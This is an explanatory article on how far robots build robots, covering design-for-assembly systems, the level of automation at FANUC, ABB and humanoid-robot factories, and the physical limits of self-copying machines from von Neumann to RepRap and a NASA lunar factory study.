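Changing the product can make assembly easier without improving the robot. In the earlier peg-and-hole example, bevelling the rim of the hole by 1 millimetre would let the peg start up to 1.05 millimetres off centre. This would raise the chance of catching the hole from 0.5% to 89%, and a compliant arm could let the slope guide the peg in. Von Arx and colleagues cite an estimate by the engineer Geoffrey Boothroyd that design for assembly can cut assembly time by up to 85%. The usual advice is to use fewer parts, make them symmetrical, and insert them from above without turning the product.

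Several research systems now generate a design together with a way for a robot to build it. Blox-Net, presented in 2025, takes the name of an object and a list of available blocks. A model that can interpret images helps design a recognisable structure and chooses among several candidates, while a physics simulation corrects unstable designs. A single robot arm stacks the blocks, which don't lock together.

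*IDfRA* (Khendry, Margadji and Pattinson, 2026) revises a design repeatedly instead of choosing among separate candidates. GPT-4o proposes a position for every block, and a simulated arm tries to build the structure. The model then reviews an animation of the result, notes missing blocks and likely weaknesses, and revises the plan. After ten revisions, it picks the best design by comparing them in pairs.

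Khendry and colleagues tested six of the final designs ten times each in simulation. The arm built three of them every time and the others 70% to 80% of the time, for an average of 87%. In one failure, the block for a giraffe's tail knocked over the neck while being moved into place, because the program did not check for collisions. A physical arm also built four designs without changes to the plans. In a survey of 100 people, respondents preferred IDfRA's designs to Blox-Net's in 54% of comparisons, so revision seems to have improved the designs' appearance only slightly. People sometimes chose a less stable structure because it looked more like the object.

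*Prompt-to-Product* uses LEGO bricks, which lock together and so allow larger structures. A language model trained on stable brick designs writes the size and position of each brick in turn. The program rejects any brick that is unavailable or overlaps another. At the end it calculates the forces between the bricks, and if the structure would collapse, it goes back to the last stable stage and continues from there. In a test of 36 prompts, 19% gave a design the robot could build. Generating eight designs at once and choosing among them raised this to 67%.

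A stable design may still be impossible to build in the order the model wrote it. The program therefore finds a new order by working out how to take the finished structure apart. At each step it checks that the arm has room to work and that the structure can stand, both on its own and when the arm pushes on it. It treats the push as an extra brick weighing one kilogram. If the structure can't take that load, the second arm supports it from below or above.

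Blocks and bricks avoid most of the difficulties of assembling a robot. They come in a few standard shapes, need no screws or wiring, and are cheap to replace if misplaced. The program by von Arx and colleagues is closer to ordinary engineering because it accepts rigid parts of any shape. If it finds no workable assembly order, it reports whether parts interlock, fall over, overlap or block a tool, and a language model suggests a change. For products that can be built, the model checks for faults such as missing alignment features and parts that could be fitted the wrong way round. Von Arx and colleagues gave examples of this advice but did not measure how much time it saves. Most of the suggested changes would also help human workers, so a better design does not necessarily make the robot the cheaper choice.

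## How much of the work in robot factories do robots do?

If robots do most of the work anywhere, robot makers' own plants are a likely place. These companies get their robots at cost, employ people who know how to program them, and can redesign a product that the robots struggle to assemble. They can also use their plants to advertise their robots. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021), Shinichi Tanzawa, then president of FANUC Europe, says the company automates its factories to prove what its products can do.

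How much of the work robots do depends heavily on the process. At FANUC, machines cut, press, cast and paint parts with very little human help, and they build some whole components. People still help assemble heavy or delicate units. In factories that make humanoid robots, people seem to do much more of the assembly, and the few humanoids reported to work there mostly move things. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and it seldom includes the hours of human work per robot, which would be the most useful number.

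### FANUC, process by process

FANUC makes industrial arms, the motors and electronics that drive them, and several kinds of machine tool. Its headquarters plants are at the foot of Mount Fuji, and it has others at Mibu, Tsukuba and Hayato.

FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that has cut metal parts for robot arms since September 2018. Robots pick rough workpieces out of bins with a magnet or a vacuum gripper, and change fingers to suit the shape. Thirteen cells, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots, then cut them. A robot finds each part with a camera, grips it and loads it into a machine. Afterwards a large robot holds the part while a small one removes the burrs, so no worker has to clamp it in a fixture. Driverless vehicles link these steps, and a conveyor takes finished parts to the robot factory next door.

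The cells can run unattended for a long time partly because, when a camera fails to find a part, the cell repeats the step instead of stopping.

FANUC calls this plant automated "from input to output", but it also says that visual inspection and "screw inspection" are hard to automate and that it is still working on them. People presumably still do some of the inspection.

Parts for the motors come from other plants. In one, robots take pressed parts out of the machines, inspect and measure them. In another, robots handle die casting, from casting to deburring. A third plant makes shafts and flanges on lathes and grinding machines that draw material from an automatic warehouse. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes everything there as automatic, from material supply through cleaning and inspection to shipping. FANUC moved this work from two factories into one in June 2024.

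FANUC claims full automation for its amplifiers, which supply current to the motors. Robots fit the circuit boards, cooling fins and fans into their enclosures and do the remaining steps through testing. For the motors, FANUC claims only "a high level of automation" in fetching parts, assembly, testing and packaging. FANUC's *Factories* makes a slightly stronger claim, that robots automate each process at the Mibu site, which produces motors, amplifiers and machine-tool controls.

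Automating the last of the human work can take a long time, as in FANUC's plant for the steel cabinets that hold its robots' control electronics. According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, the plant opened in 2000 as the company's first attempt at full automation, with robots cutting, bending, welding and painting the sheet metal, but minor stoppages and awkward handling of parts hampered the automation. A second building in 2011 had a new layout, stores of parts between steps so that machines waited less, and robots with built-in cameras. A third, in 2016, added automatic checks of bending angles and welds. FANUC refitted the first building in 2022, giving it 40% more capacity than the third. The goal was to run for long hours "with minimal staff", so the plan still included some people after 22 years.

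It is less clear who assembles the arms. FANUC's description of its robot factory begins with finished robots, which machines carry to a test area and run continuously before inspection and shipping. In the 2021 interview, Tanzawa said that robots assemble new robots at one of the company's factories and that production as a whole is "almost completely" automated, with more than 4,000 robots at work. He did not say what share of the assembly steps robots do. The idea is old at FANUC. Inaba and Sakakibara (2009), in *Industrial Intelligent Robots*, cite a 1996 conference paper about a two-armed robot that builds "mini robots".

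FANUC gives more detail about its machine tools, which it says people and robots build together. Robots alone assemble the tool changers of the Robodrill, a small machining centre, but workers build its spindles alongside collaborative robots, which are arms designed to be safe near people. Workers and collaborative robots also fit the heavy parts of the Roboshot, an injection-moulding machine, and the Robocut, which cuts metal with an electrified wire. So people still help to build the kinds of machine that FANUC uses to make parts for its products.

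Few outsiders have seen inside these plants. A 2010 Bloomberg Businessweek article, quoted by BLDGBLOG (2010), includes the remark that a factory floor the size of a football field might have four people on it. The article also says that FANUC rarely lets outsiders in. At the company's open house in April 2014, a busload of visitors walked through a huge hall of untended machines. Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, reports that a single worker, carrying what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment, drew the whole crowd's attention. Hot Air (2017) quotes a later visitor who got "little more than a glimpse" of factories where hundreds of robots built other robots around the clock, stopping only when storage space ran out.

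These reports agree that very few people are on the factory floor. They are weaker evidence of how many people the plants need, because FANUC chose what its visitors saw and a count of people in one hall leaves out those elsewhere. According to Tanzawa, most people in the factories are engineers who work behind the scenes and get an alarm on their phones when something goes wrong.

### Fifty robots a day and thirty days alone

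FANUC's robots are often said to build 50 robots every 24 hours and to be able to run unattended for 30 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* repeats both figures, attributing them only to "one estimate". Both appeared more than twenty years ago, in a June 2003 article in the magazine Business 2.0. That article quoted Gary Zywiol, a FANUC vice-president, saying that the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights. Jerry Perez of FANUC's American branch told Machine Design that the company had publicized its lights-out methods in 2001, when it had "robots making robots, robots making the motors".

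The 30-day figure very probably refers to machining. Interempresas' *FANUC dyed yellow technology* gives a running time of 720 hours, or 30 days, for the Robot Cell, FANUC's third generation of automatic machining system. The first generation, in the 1980s, could run for 24 hours. People fixed workpieces to pallets in advance, and the machine worked through the store of pallets overnight. In the 1990s, a taller store with more pallets extended this to 72 hours. The Robot Cell uses what FANUC calls intelligent robots. FANUC's own overview of its factories mentions long unmanned running only for machining.

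To run unmanned for a month, a factory needs reliable robots and a system that stores blanks, delivers them to the machines and takes the finished parts away. If each part takes half an hour to cut, one machine uses 1,440 blanks in 30 days. Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, interviewed Tetsuro Mori of the Japanese company Seibu Electric, who created the material-handling system that FANUC used. Kusuda argues that earlier reports praised the robots but overlooked this system, without which the plant could not have run unmanned.

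The evidence supports the claim that some of FANUC's machining cells could run unattended for up to a month and that a small staff oversaw highly automated assembly. It does not support the claim that the factory could make 1,500 robots in a month with nobody present. The figure of 50 robots a day includes assembly, because it counts finished robots, but that doesn't mean assembly ran unattended for 30 days. The figure also dates from 2003, so it is not a guide to FANUC's output in 2026.

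"Lights-out" was also a loose term at the time. The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002) found that American companies often used it for a single unattended shift or one part of a plant. Evans Findings, a metal-stamping firm in Rhode Island, ran its machines unattended from 3 p.m. to 10:30 p.m. and made about 5% of its products without labour.

The same article explains why a company might keep a few people even when it could replace them. Steve Ward, a manager at IBM, recalled that the company had once hoped to assemble products such as printers without any people, but found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money". IBM got more from spending the money on products that were easier to assemble. Another risk is that a fault goes unnoticed when nobody is there. At one small machine shop, a die broke at night while shaping an expensive alloy. The machine could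 not alert anyone, and the losses wiped out the quarter's profit, according to Manbir Sodhi, an engineering professor who visited the shop.

### ABB's cells in Shanghai

ABB, a Swiss-based rival of FANUC, opened a $150 million robot factory in Shanghai in December 2022. The 67,000-square-metre site includes a research centre and makes ABB's whole range of robots. Robots drive screws, assemble parts and handle materials in modular cells rather than on fixed assembly lines, and autonomous mobile robots carry parts between the cells.

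FANUC's plants mostly specialise, with one for cabinets and another for amplifiers, for example, so each machine can repeat the same work for years. ABB gives up some of that repetition so that it can change products. A flexible cell can switch from small robot arms to large ones when sales shift, while a line built only for small arms would stand idle. Someone has to prepare new programs and tools for each switch, and ABB first tests changes on a digital twin, a computer model of the factory.

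ABB says that people work alongside the robots at the plant and share tasks with them, so its description of the plant as "fully automated" can't mean that the plant runs without labour. ABB does not give the number of workers or the share of assembly steps that robots do. FANUC gives much better evidence on those points because it describes each process separately, though its account has a gap at the assembly of the arms. Neither company's account mentions humanoids on the line.

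### Factories that make humanoids

Humanoids and the plants that make them are newer, and humanoid designs are less settled. Much of what companies say about these plants is about planned capacity or work they expect humanoids to do.

| Factory | Planned capacity | Output | Humanoids' work | Arms' and other machines' work | People's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, BotQ | 12,000 a year | 1,000 Figure 03 robots by early November 2026 | Planned for 2025: assembling components, carrying parts. Not mentioned in the 2026 account | Dispensing grease; testing and loading battery cells | Oversight and, it seems, most other assembly |
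| UBTECH, Liuzhou | Over 10,000 a year | Production began on 12 September 2026; total not reported | Unstacking, palletising, loading, transport | Collaborative arms, manipulators, vehicles and rotating workbenches | Working beside the robots; exact tasks not reported |
| Leju and Dongfang, Foshan | 10,000 a year | Not reported | None reported | Delivering, weighing and counting parts; helping with assembly | Assembly, wiring, calibration, testing |
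| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million a year | Early production; number not disclosed | Planned: practising tasks, then industrial jobs for customers | Not reported | Not reported |

When Figure announced BotQ in 2025, it said under the heading "Robots Building Robots" that its humanoids would help build other humanoids that year. They would assemble components and carry goods between stations in place of conveyors. In April 2026, Figure described the line in some detail but did not mention any humanoids working on it. It said that finished robots went to research, data collection, household tasks and the development of commercial uses. Some humanoids may work at BotQ anyway, but Figure had advertised the idea and would have had good reason to report success.

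Ordinary automation at BotQ is easier to document. Besides the machine that dispenses grease, Figure uses a robot to pick up, scan and test every battery cell before it goes into a pack, because the robot is much faster than a person. The company automates steps where a machine would improve quality or speed. It says automation has been rare in humanoid production because volumes were low.

By April 2026 Figure had delivered more than 350 of its third-generation robots and had raised its production rate from one a day to one an hour. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports that it reached its 1,000th in early November. That is about 650 robots in roughly six months, or 25 a week. At one an hour, the line would make 25 robots in just 25 hours, so it looks like the line can reach the hourly rate but did not sustain it. Even running nonstop at that rate, it would make only 8,760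 robots a year, short of the planned 12,000.

Figure reported in April that its first-pass yield, the share of robots that need no repairs during production, was about 80% and improving every week. At that yield, a factory making 12,000 robots a year would have to repair about 2,400 of them.

UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou comes closest to having robots build robots. Humanoids, which Gasgoo identifies as the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, load and unload the line, while collaborative arms, manipulators and people do other work around workbenches that rotate 360 degrees. UBTECH and the German company Siemens first modelled the workshop in software, including its shelves and vehicles, to reduce the time spent correcting faults on site.

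The plant's stated pace of one robot every ten minutes is consistent with its stated figure of 10,000 robots a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or roughly 42 weeks of single eight-hour shifts, five days a week. But 10,000 a year is the plant's capacity, not the number of robots it has made. UBTECH sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened, and the line could have made all of them in 154 hours, or about four weeks. (UBTECH's total of 16,123 humanoids for the same period is mostly smaller machines.) Sales of full-size models would have to rise more than fivefold from that level to fill the plant. This is possible, since they had grown about twentyfold in a year, and HumanoidMegaHub reports that Counterpoint Research ranked UBTECH third in worldwide humanoid shipments in the third quarter.

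Ten minutes is also the interval between finished robots, not the time it takes to build one. The human labour in each robot is

$$h = W\,t,$$

where $W$ is the number of people working on the line and $t$ is the interval. With 60 people on the line, an interval of ten minutes means ten hours of labour per robot. With six people it means one hour. A company can therefore halve the interval by hiring twice as many workers, without automating anything. To show that robots are taking over the work, it would have to publish $W$ as well as $t$, and count the people who repair robots and restock the line.

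A journalist from People's Daily Online who visited the Foshan plant of Leju and Dongfang reported that machines manage most of the flow of materials. A storage cabinet opens when it recognises a worker, then weighs and counts what is left, so it can detect a single missing screw. Driverless vehicles take the sorted parts to the workstations. People and automated equipment build the robots together, then a technician gives each robot a firm push to test its balance. The report describes humanoids only as products, not as workers. The visit is better evidence than a press release, although the plant presumably chose what to show.

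Tesla's plans are by far the largest. The company has begun what it calls early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, and has installed the "vast majority" of a line meant to make a million a year, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in October that reaching that rate would take "a year, maybe longer". But Tesla's third-quarter report gives no output for Optimus and leaves its capacity blank (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). In early December, Musk repeated the forecast, putting large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*), but he still gave no number of robots (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

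One reason for the slow start is the number of parts. Optimus has about 10,000, 易 reports, and the scarcest one limits how fast the factory can build robots. If each part had a 99.99% chance of being in stock on a given day, independently of the others, the factory would have all of them on only about 37% of days.

The design of Optimus is also unfinished. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk named the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability as problems to solve, including making sure a robot does not wear out after a month. An Optimus engineer singled out the hand and some custom gears. Fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant wear. Tesla also lacks training data, because it has no working fleet of robots to record. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks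 in what it calls an Optimus Academy. The Fremont line would make that many in a week or less at full rate. Lambert doubts Musk's claim that nobody is close to Tesla, and considers XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics at least as far along.

Tesla plans a second-generation line in Texas with a long-term target of ten million robots a year. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) describes drone footage that showed most of the main steel structure in place by September, on land that workers had only just cleared in March. This outside evidence confirms that Tesla is putting up the building, but it doesn't show what share of the factory's work robots will do.

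### How humanoids compare with workers

In January 2026, UBTECH said that its Walker S2, a full-size industrial humanoid, was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. UBTECH's target is 80% by 2027. A company has little reason to understate its own product, so the figure is believable as an upper limit. However, it applies to the Walker S2, not to the Cruzr models that UBTECH uses in Liuzhou.

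The Walker S2 changes its own batteries and can work almost continuously. Even at half a worker's pace, it would do as much in 16 hours as the worker does in eight. The longer hours help with jobs that can wait, such as clearing a stack of boxes overnight. They help less on an assembly line, because each station has to finish before the next product arrives. If a product comes every ten minutes and a humanoid needs twenty, the factory must put two humanoids on the job or slow the whole line down.

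Customers are still at the trial stage. Airbus has agreed to buy Walker S2s and calls the project "early concept testing", while the American chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought some for its semiconductor plants. MERICS notes that these robots could end up helping to make parts for other humanoids, since UBTECH uses Texas Instruments components in its robots.

The best-documented factory job for a humanoid robot is loading sheet metal at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, Figure's second-generation robot, took three parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture to within 5 millimetres, and ordinary industrial arms then welded them. A person had previously done this job. Figure reports that over 11 months the robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, contributing to the production of over 30,000 cars.

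Figure also lists what the job required: a full cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, correct placement in more than 99% of cycles, and no human interventions during a shift. These were targets, and Figure did not publish the results against them. Its totals allow a rough check on the first. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles. Spread over 1,250 hours, that is one cycle every

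$$\frac{1{,}250 \times 3{,}600}{30{,}000} = 150\ \text{seconds}.$$

At 84 seconds per cycle, the robot would have completed about 53,600 cycles in the same time, so it averaged about 56% of the required rate. The robot may not have caused the shortfall, since the running time could include testing or waiting for the line, and all the totals are rounded. But the figures do not show that it kept pace with a worker throughout.

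The accuracy target is also less strict than it looks. At 84 seconds per cycle, a robot could complete about 430 cycles in a ten-hour shift, so one that got 99% of them right would still load parts wrongly about four times a shift. Unless the robot corrected those errors itself, someone would have to intervene, and the robot would miss the target of no interventions.

BMW supports Figure's main claims. Torka says in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the robot helped produce more than 30,000 cars over ten months, and that the trial showed humanoids can safely repeat precise steps in real production. As a customer, BMW is a better source than Figure, but it was also promoting the project and gave no speeds or error rates. The robot's forearm failed more often than any other hardware, so Figure removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist of Figure 03.

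Newer trials have not produced a better comparison with workers. Google DeepMind did not report how long the Apollo humanoid's work at Mercedes-Benz took. In BMW's next project, Figure 03 will do a similar job, picking unsorted parts out of large containers and putting them on a trolley in the order they are needed on the line. Torka says this work is about to start. An automated train or mobile robot will then take the parts to the line, where BMW's employees will fit them to the cars.

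## Could a group of machines make a complete copy of itself?

The factories in the last section buy steel, magnets, chips and machine tools from suppliers, who depend on other suppliers. A group of machines that made a complete copy of itself would have to do all these suppliers' work too. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that this is logically possible. But nobody has built such a group, and every physical attempt so far has relied on parts or materials that people supplied.

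### Von Neumann's argument

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, reviews two objections to self-copying machines and explains how von Neumann's work answers them. The first, a common one, is that machines can make only things simpler than themselves. For example, no number of cars can make the assembly line that produces them. The second is that a machine needs a description of itself to build its own copy. If that description is part of the machine, it seems that it must also describe itself, and so contain a further description, without end.

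Von Neumann's design has three devices and a separate description. The constructor reads a description and builds whatever machine it describes. The copier duplicates any description without acting on it. The controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and finally puts the new description into the new machine and starts it. Now give the three devices a description of themselves. If $M$ stands for the devices together and $d(M)$ for their description, the result is

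$$M + d(M) \;\longrightarrow\; \underbrace{M + d(M)}_{\text{original}} \;+\; \underbrace{M + d(M)}_{\text{copy}}.$$

The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. This avoids the regress because $d(M)$ has to describe only the three devices, not itself. A factory could do the same if it kept drawings of all its machines, including its photocopier. It would build a second set of machines from the drawings and photocopy the drawings for the new factory, so it would need no drawing of the drawings. Living cells do something similar when they read their DNA to make proteins and separately copy it for their offspring.

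To make the argument rigorous, von Neumann worked with a grid of squares, each in one of 29 possible states. Fixed rules change each square according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He designed a pattern that extends an arm into an empty part of the grid and builds another pattern there, which can be a copy of the whole machine. Programmers have since run complete versions of the machine on ordinary computers.

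This proves that a machine can make another machine as complex as itself, but it leaves out most of what makes manufacturing hard. In von Neumann's earlier, less formal version, the machine is surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part at random, checks it against the instructions and either attaches it or throws it back. The parts are supplied to the machine and are already complicated. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) also points out that he ignored fuel and energy.

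The grid also leaves out precision, because a square is either in the right state or not, while a physical part is always slightly off. If each generation of machine tools had errors 10% larger than the one before, the errors would be 2.6 times as large after ten generations. Machinists avoid this by measuring and correcting. They can even make a plate flatter than any they started with by rubbing three plates against one another in turn. A self-copying group would therefore need measuring instruments and finishing processes, and would have to copy those too.

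Physical machines also wear out. If a group takes a year to make its own weight in machinery and each machine lasts ten years, about a tenth of its output goes to replacing worn-out machines. If the group takes more than ten years to make its own weight, its machines wear out faster than it can replace them.

### Closure

Closure is the share of what a system needs to copy itself that it can make or supply itself. Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish three kinds:

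- Matter closure means that the system can obtain its materials and turn them into all of its parts.
- Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, to run the whole process.
- Information closure means that it can direct the work without outside control.

A system can have some kinds of closure but not others. A lunar factory that mined its own ore and built its own solar panels but took orders from operators on Earth would lack only information closure. Matter closure also depends on quantity and speed. A factory that can make every kind of part, but only half the bearings it needs, can't finish a copy on time.

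Full closure, according to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, requires a system to make all its components and also the tools that make them. This can look like another endless regress, since the tools have parts, which need further tools. Freitas and Gilbreath explain when the list ends. Suppose a design starts with $n_0$ kinds of part, and that making each kind requires, on average, $r$ further kinds that are not yet on the list. If $r$ stays the same at every stage and is below 1, the total is

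$$n_0\,(1 + r + r^2 + \cdots) = \frac{n_0}{1-r}.$$

A design with 1,000 kinds of part grows to 2,000 if $r$ is 0.5 and to 10,000 if $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ is 1 or more, the list never ends. Human industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, so its list must be finite. Standard parts shorten the list, since a lathe and a milling machine can use the same motors, screws and bearings. But Freitas and Gilbreath say the smallest self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

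### Why 96% is very different from 100%

Consider a one-tonne system that makes 96% of its own mass. It has to import the other 4%, or 40 kilograms, for each copy. With a closure of $c$, a mass of $M$ and yearly imports of $I$, the number of copies it can make in a year is at most

$$\frac{I}{(1-c)\,M} = \frac{10{,}000\ \text{kg}}{0.04 \times 1{,}000\ \text{kg}} = 250$$

if ten tonnes of imports arrive each year.

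Suppose that each system takes a year to copy itself and that none wears out. One system becomes two, then four, and after eight years there are 256. Imports first limit growth in the ninth year, when 256 new copies would need 10.24 tonnes of imported parts, so the group can make only 250. It makes 250 in every later year, so growth is now linear. After 16 years there are 2,256 systems, whereas continued doubling would have produced 65,536.

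Raising closure to 99% would allow 1,000 copies a year, but growth would still become linear. Growth can stay exponential only if the supply of imports grows at the same rate. For example, the systems might sell some of their output to pay their suppliers to expand. The rate at which the suppliers' factories expanded would then limit growth, however fast the robots could copy themselves.

Measuring closure by mass can also be misleading. A gram of microchips and a gram of steel count equally, although making the microchips takes far more machinery. A system that makes 96% of its mass may therefore do much less than 96% of the work needed to copy itself.

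### Chips, bearings and magnets

Freitas and Gilbreath call the small share of parts that a system has to import "vitamin parts". Their examples include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They cite several studies of manufacturing in space that put achievable closure at 90% to 96%, but those studies covered factories making products other than copies of themselves.

Chips are probably the hardest of these parts to make. Their smallest features are often only tens of nanometres wide, and making a chip takes very pure silicon, hundreds of steps and a clean building full of specialised machines. Those machines contain chips themselves, along with lenses and lasers. Even a group that needs only 100 advanced chips a year needs most of the same kinds of machine as one that needs a million.

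Bearings are difficult to make because their balls and tracks have to be hard, smooth and round, often to within a micrometre. The machines that grind them have spindles that turn on precision bearings. A group of machines that can't make good bearings therefore can't replace its grinding machines as they wear out.

The strongest motor magnets contain neodymium. Refiners have to separate it from chemically similar elements in many stages. Magnet makers then grind a neodymium alloy into powder, align it in a magnetic field, press it and heat it. Ordinary ground also contains little neodymium. Freitas and Gilbreath list 38.2 parts per million in the soil of the Moon's dark plains and assume that a plant can recover 93% of any element. At that rate, the plant would have to process about 28 tonnes of soil to produce one kilogram of neodymium.

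The same kind of calculation shows that the last few per cent of a factory's materials can require most of the soil it processes. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated how much lunar soil a factory would need, per kilogram of new machinery, to obtain every element it used. The figure was 2,984 kilograms for a factory using 84 elements in the proportions that American industry consumes them, 1,631 for a mixture of 28 elements, and 45 for their own lunar design, which used only 18. In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil supplied more than 90% of the required mass. They conclude that importing the last 5% to 10% may be cheaper.

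These figures count only the elements, not the difficulty of turning them into parts such as bearings. They still suggest redesigning the machines to avoid materials that are hard to produce, instead of learning to make everything. For example, a motor can work without neodymium if the designer accepts more weight for the same torque. The lunar design replaces the plastic insulation on its wires with spun basalt, a volcanic rock. Avoiding chips is much harder, because a robot without them has no controller.

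### Copying from finished modules

How impressive a self-copying machine is depends on what people give it. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a row of identical industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. The first robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, which starts working. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but people did nearly all the work beforehand.

They proposed a development programme in which the supplies become simpler in stages. In the first stage, a robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts and subassemblies and transfers its program to the copy, which must then build another copy. In the second, the robot also makes useful products. In the third, it receives only metal ingots, bars and sheets, and in the fourth, only ore and soil. The hardware demonstrations below mostly belong to the first stage, and some do less than it requires.

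One of the earliest such systems, which Suthakorn and others built in 2003, used large subassemblies. According to Jones and colleagues, it assembled a copy of its robot in 135 seconds with the help of three assembly stations, but it did not copy the stations.

Molecubes, from Cornell University, are motorised cubes that hold together at their faces. Each has two halves that swivel against each other along a diagonal cut, so a stack can bend, pick up another cube and put it down. Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005), in *Self-reproducing machines*, reported that a four-cube robot built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. People only had to keep two feeding points stocked with cubes. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* adds that the half-built copy helped with its own construction and that plates in the floor supplied power.

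Every cube came with a motor and a microprocessor that already held the instructions for replication, so the robot made none of its own parts and did not need to copy its description. It also generated none of its own power. The robot demonstrated only assembly, and with just four identical modules. This was still an achievement, because it had to build something as tall as itself without toppling over.

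The Truss Link, a more recent module, is a bar that lengthens from 28 to 43 centimetres, with a magnetic connector at each end. It weighs 280 grams and costs more than $200 in materials. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) use these links to build robots that grow by absorbing more links. They define robot metabolism as growth in which the only supplies are energy and robot parts, and the only help comes from other robots made of the same parts.

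In the main experiment, three links formed a triangle and three others formed a three-pointed star. The triangle and star joined, crawled off a ledge and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. It then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which raised its speed down a 10-degree slope by 66.5%. In another test, a robot dropped a link that had run out of power and replaced it with a fresh one. This is a rare demonstration of how such a machine might cope with wear, although people would have to supply the fresh links.

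In all the physical experiments, a person controlled the links from a keyboard, sometimes by triggering pre-programmed movements. Folding into a tetrahedron was especially hard. Wyder and colleagues adjusted the course over 37 attempts, and after the last adjustment they first succeeded on the sixth try. They also ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each, in which the links moved at random. The flat shape that precedes the tetrahedron appeared in 44.3% of runs, but the tetrahedron never did. Wyder and colleagues argue that it would have appeared with more runs. That may be true, but it is little help in estimating how long a useful machine would take to form.

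They came closest to replication when one robot helped to build another. A seven-link robot stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot and lifted the middle of a flat arrangement of six links until the loose ends could join. It took 61 trials to find a suitable layout, and the method then worked in three of ten attempts. The new tetrahedron had one link fewer than its helper, so it was not a full copy. People had also built the slopes, ledge and platform. Wyder and colleagues call the robots "very simple" and the field nascent.

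### Smaller blocks and printed parts

Lattice-building robots use simpler supplies for most of what they build. They crawl over a structure like inchworms and add blocks of open lattice to it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology want to make the robots from the same kind of blocks as the structure. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, by Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, describes a system in which robots could assemble more robots, or larger ones, to speed up a big job. According to a university report quoted in Popular Science's *These robots can build almost anything*, the newer blocks can carry power and data as well as loads.

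The physical results are more modest. Smith, Kyaw and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly*, describe the 2022 work on self-replication as a proposal, and say that the first hardware for it, from 2024, could build only desktop-sized objects. Their own robots assemble metre-scale structures from blocks that snap together. Because the blocks guide themselves into place, a robot can be off by about half the lattice spacing, which is roughly 3 centimetres here. That is a much larger margin than the peg and hole discussed earlier allowed, so simple robots can build accurate structures, though the precision comes from the machines that made the blocks. Kyaw, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Reconfigurable Structural Robotic Assembly*, report building a chair, a bench, a door and a table that held more than 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms), but no new robots.

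Jones and colleagues describe a design with a larger variety of parts, a machine by Moses that moved a tool along straight axes. It could assemble a copy of itself from 16 types of snap-fit part, but it needed outside help to finish because its structure bent too much.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that lays down melted plastic, goes a step further because it makes some of its own parts. Jones and colleagues designed it to print as many of its components as possible and to use cheap, widely available parts for the rest. They rejected milling because a milling machine needs a massive base to resist the cutting forces, and that base would be hard for the machine to reproduce. They also ruled out processes that need a laser because a printer was unlikely to be able to make one. In *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, Sells used a RepRap to print a set of its own parts,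 which went into a working copy of the machine.

RepRap's website says that the machine can make 70% of itself, and that future versions will make their own circuitry but not their chips. People supply the plastic and the remaining parts, and assemble the printer. Jones and colleagues planned it this way, arguing that machines are good at making parts accurately and tirelessly, while people are good at putting them together. They compare RepRap, which makes useful plastic objects for its owners, to clover, which needs bees to reproduce and gives them nectar in return.

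By their estimates, there were about 2,500 RepRaps after a year and a half and about 4,500 after two and a half years. That is an average of about 139 new machines a month in the first year and a half and 167 a month in the following year. Growth looks closer to linear than exponential, although two rough estimates aren't enough to be sure. The number of people who wanted to build a printer may have limited growth, since each copy needed a willing owner as well as a set of parts.

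Jones and colleagues also question whether full closure is worth pursuing on Earth, because almost every living species depends on others and very few can live on minerals alone. A self-sufficient machine makes more sense in space, where parts such as motors are harder to deliver.

### The NASA study: copying from ore

NASA's 1980 study is the most detailed of these proposals for copying from raw material, but it was a design exercise and nobody built the factory. In the design, a 100-ton "seed" unpacks itself on the Moon into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots dig up soil, and a chemical plant extracts the elements. Other machines cast and cut parts, assembly robots put them together, and a canopy of solar cells supplies the power. Each year the seed makes 100 tons of its own components.

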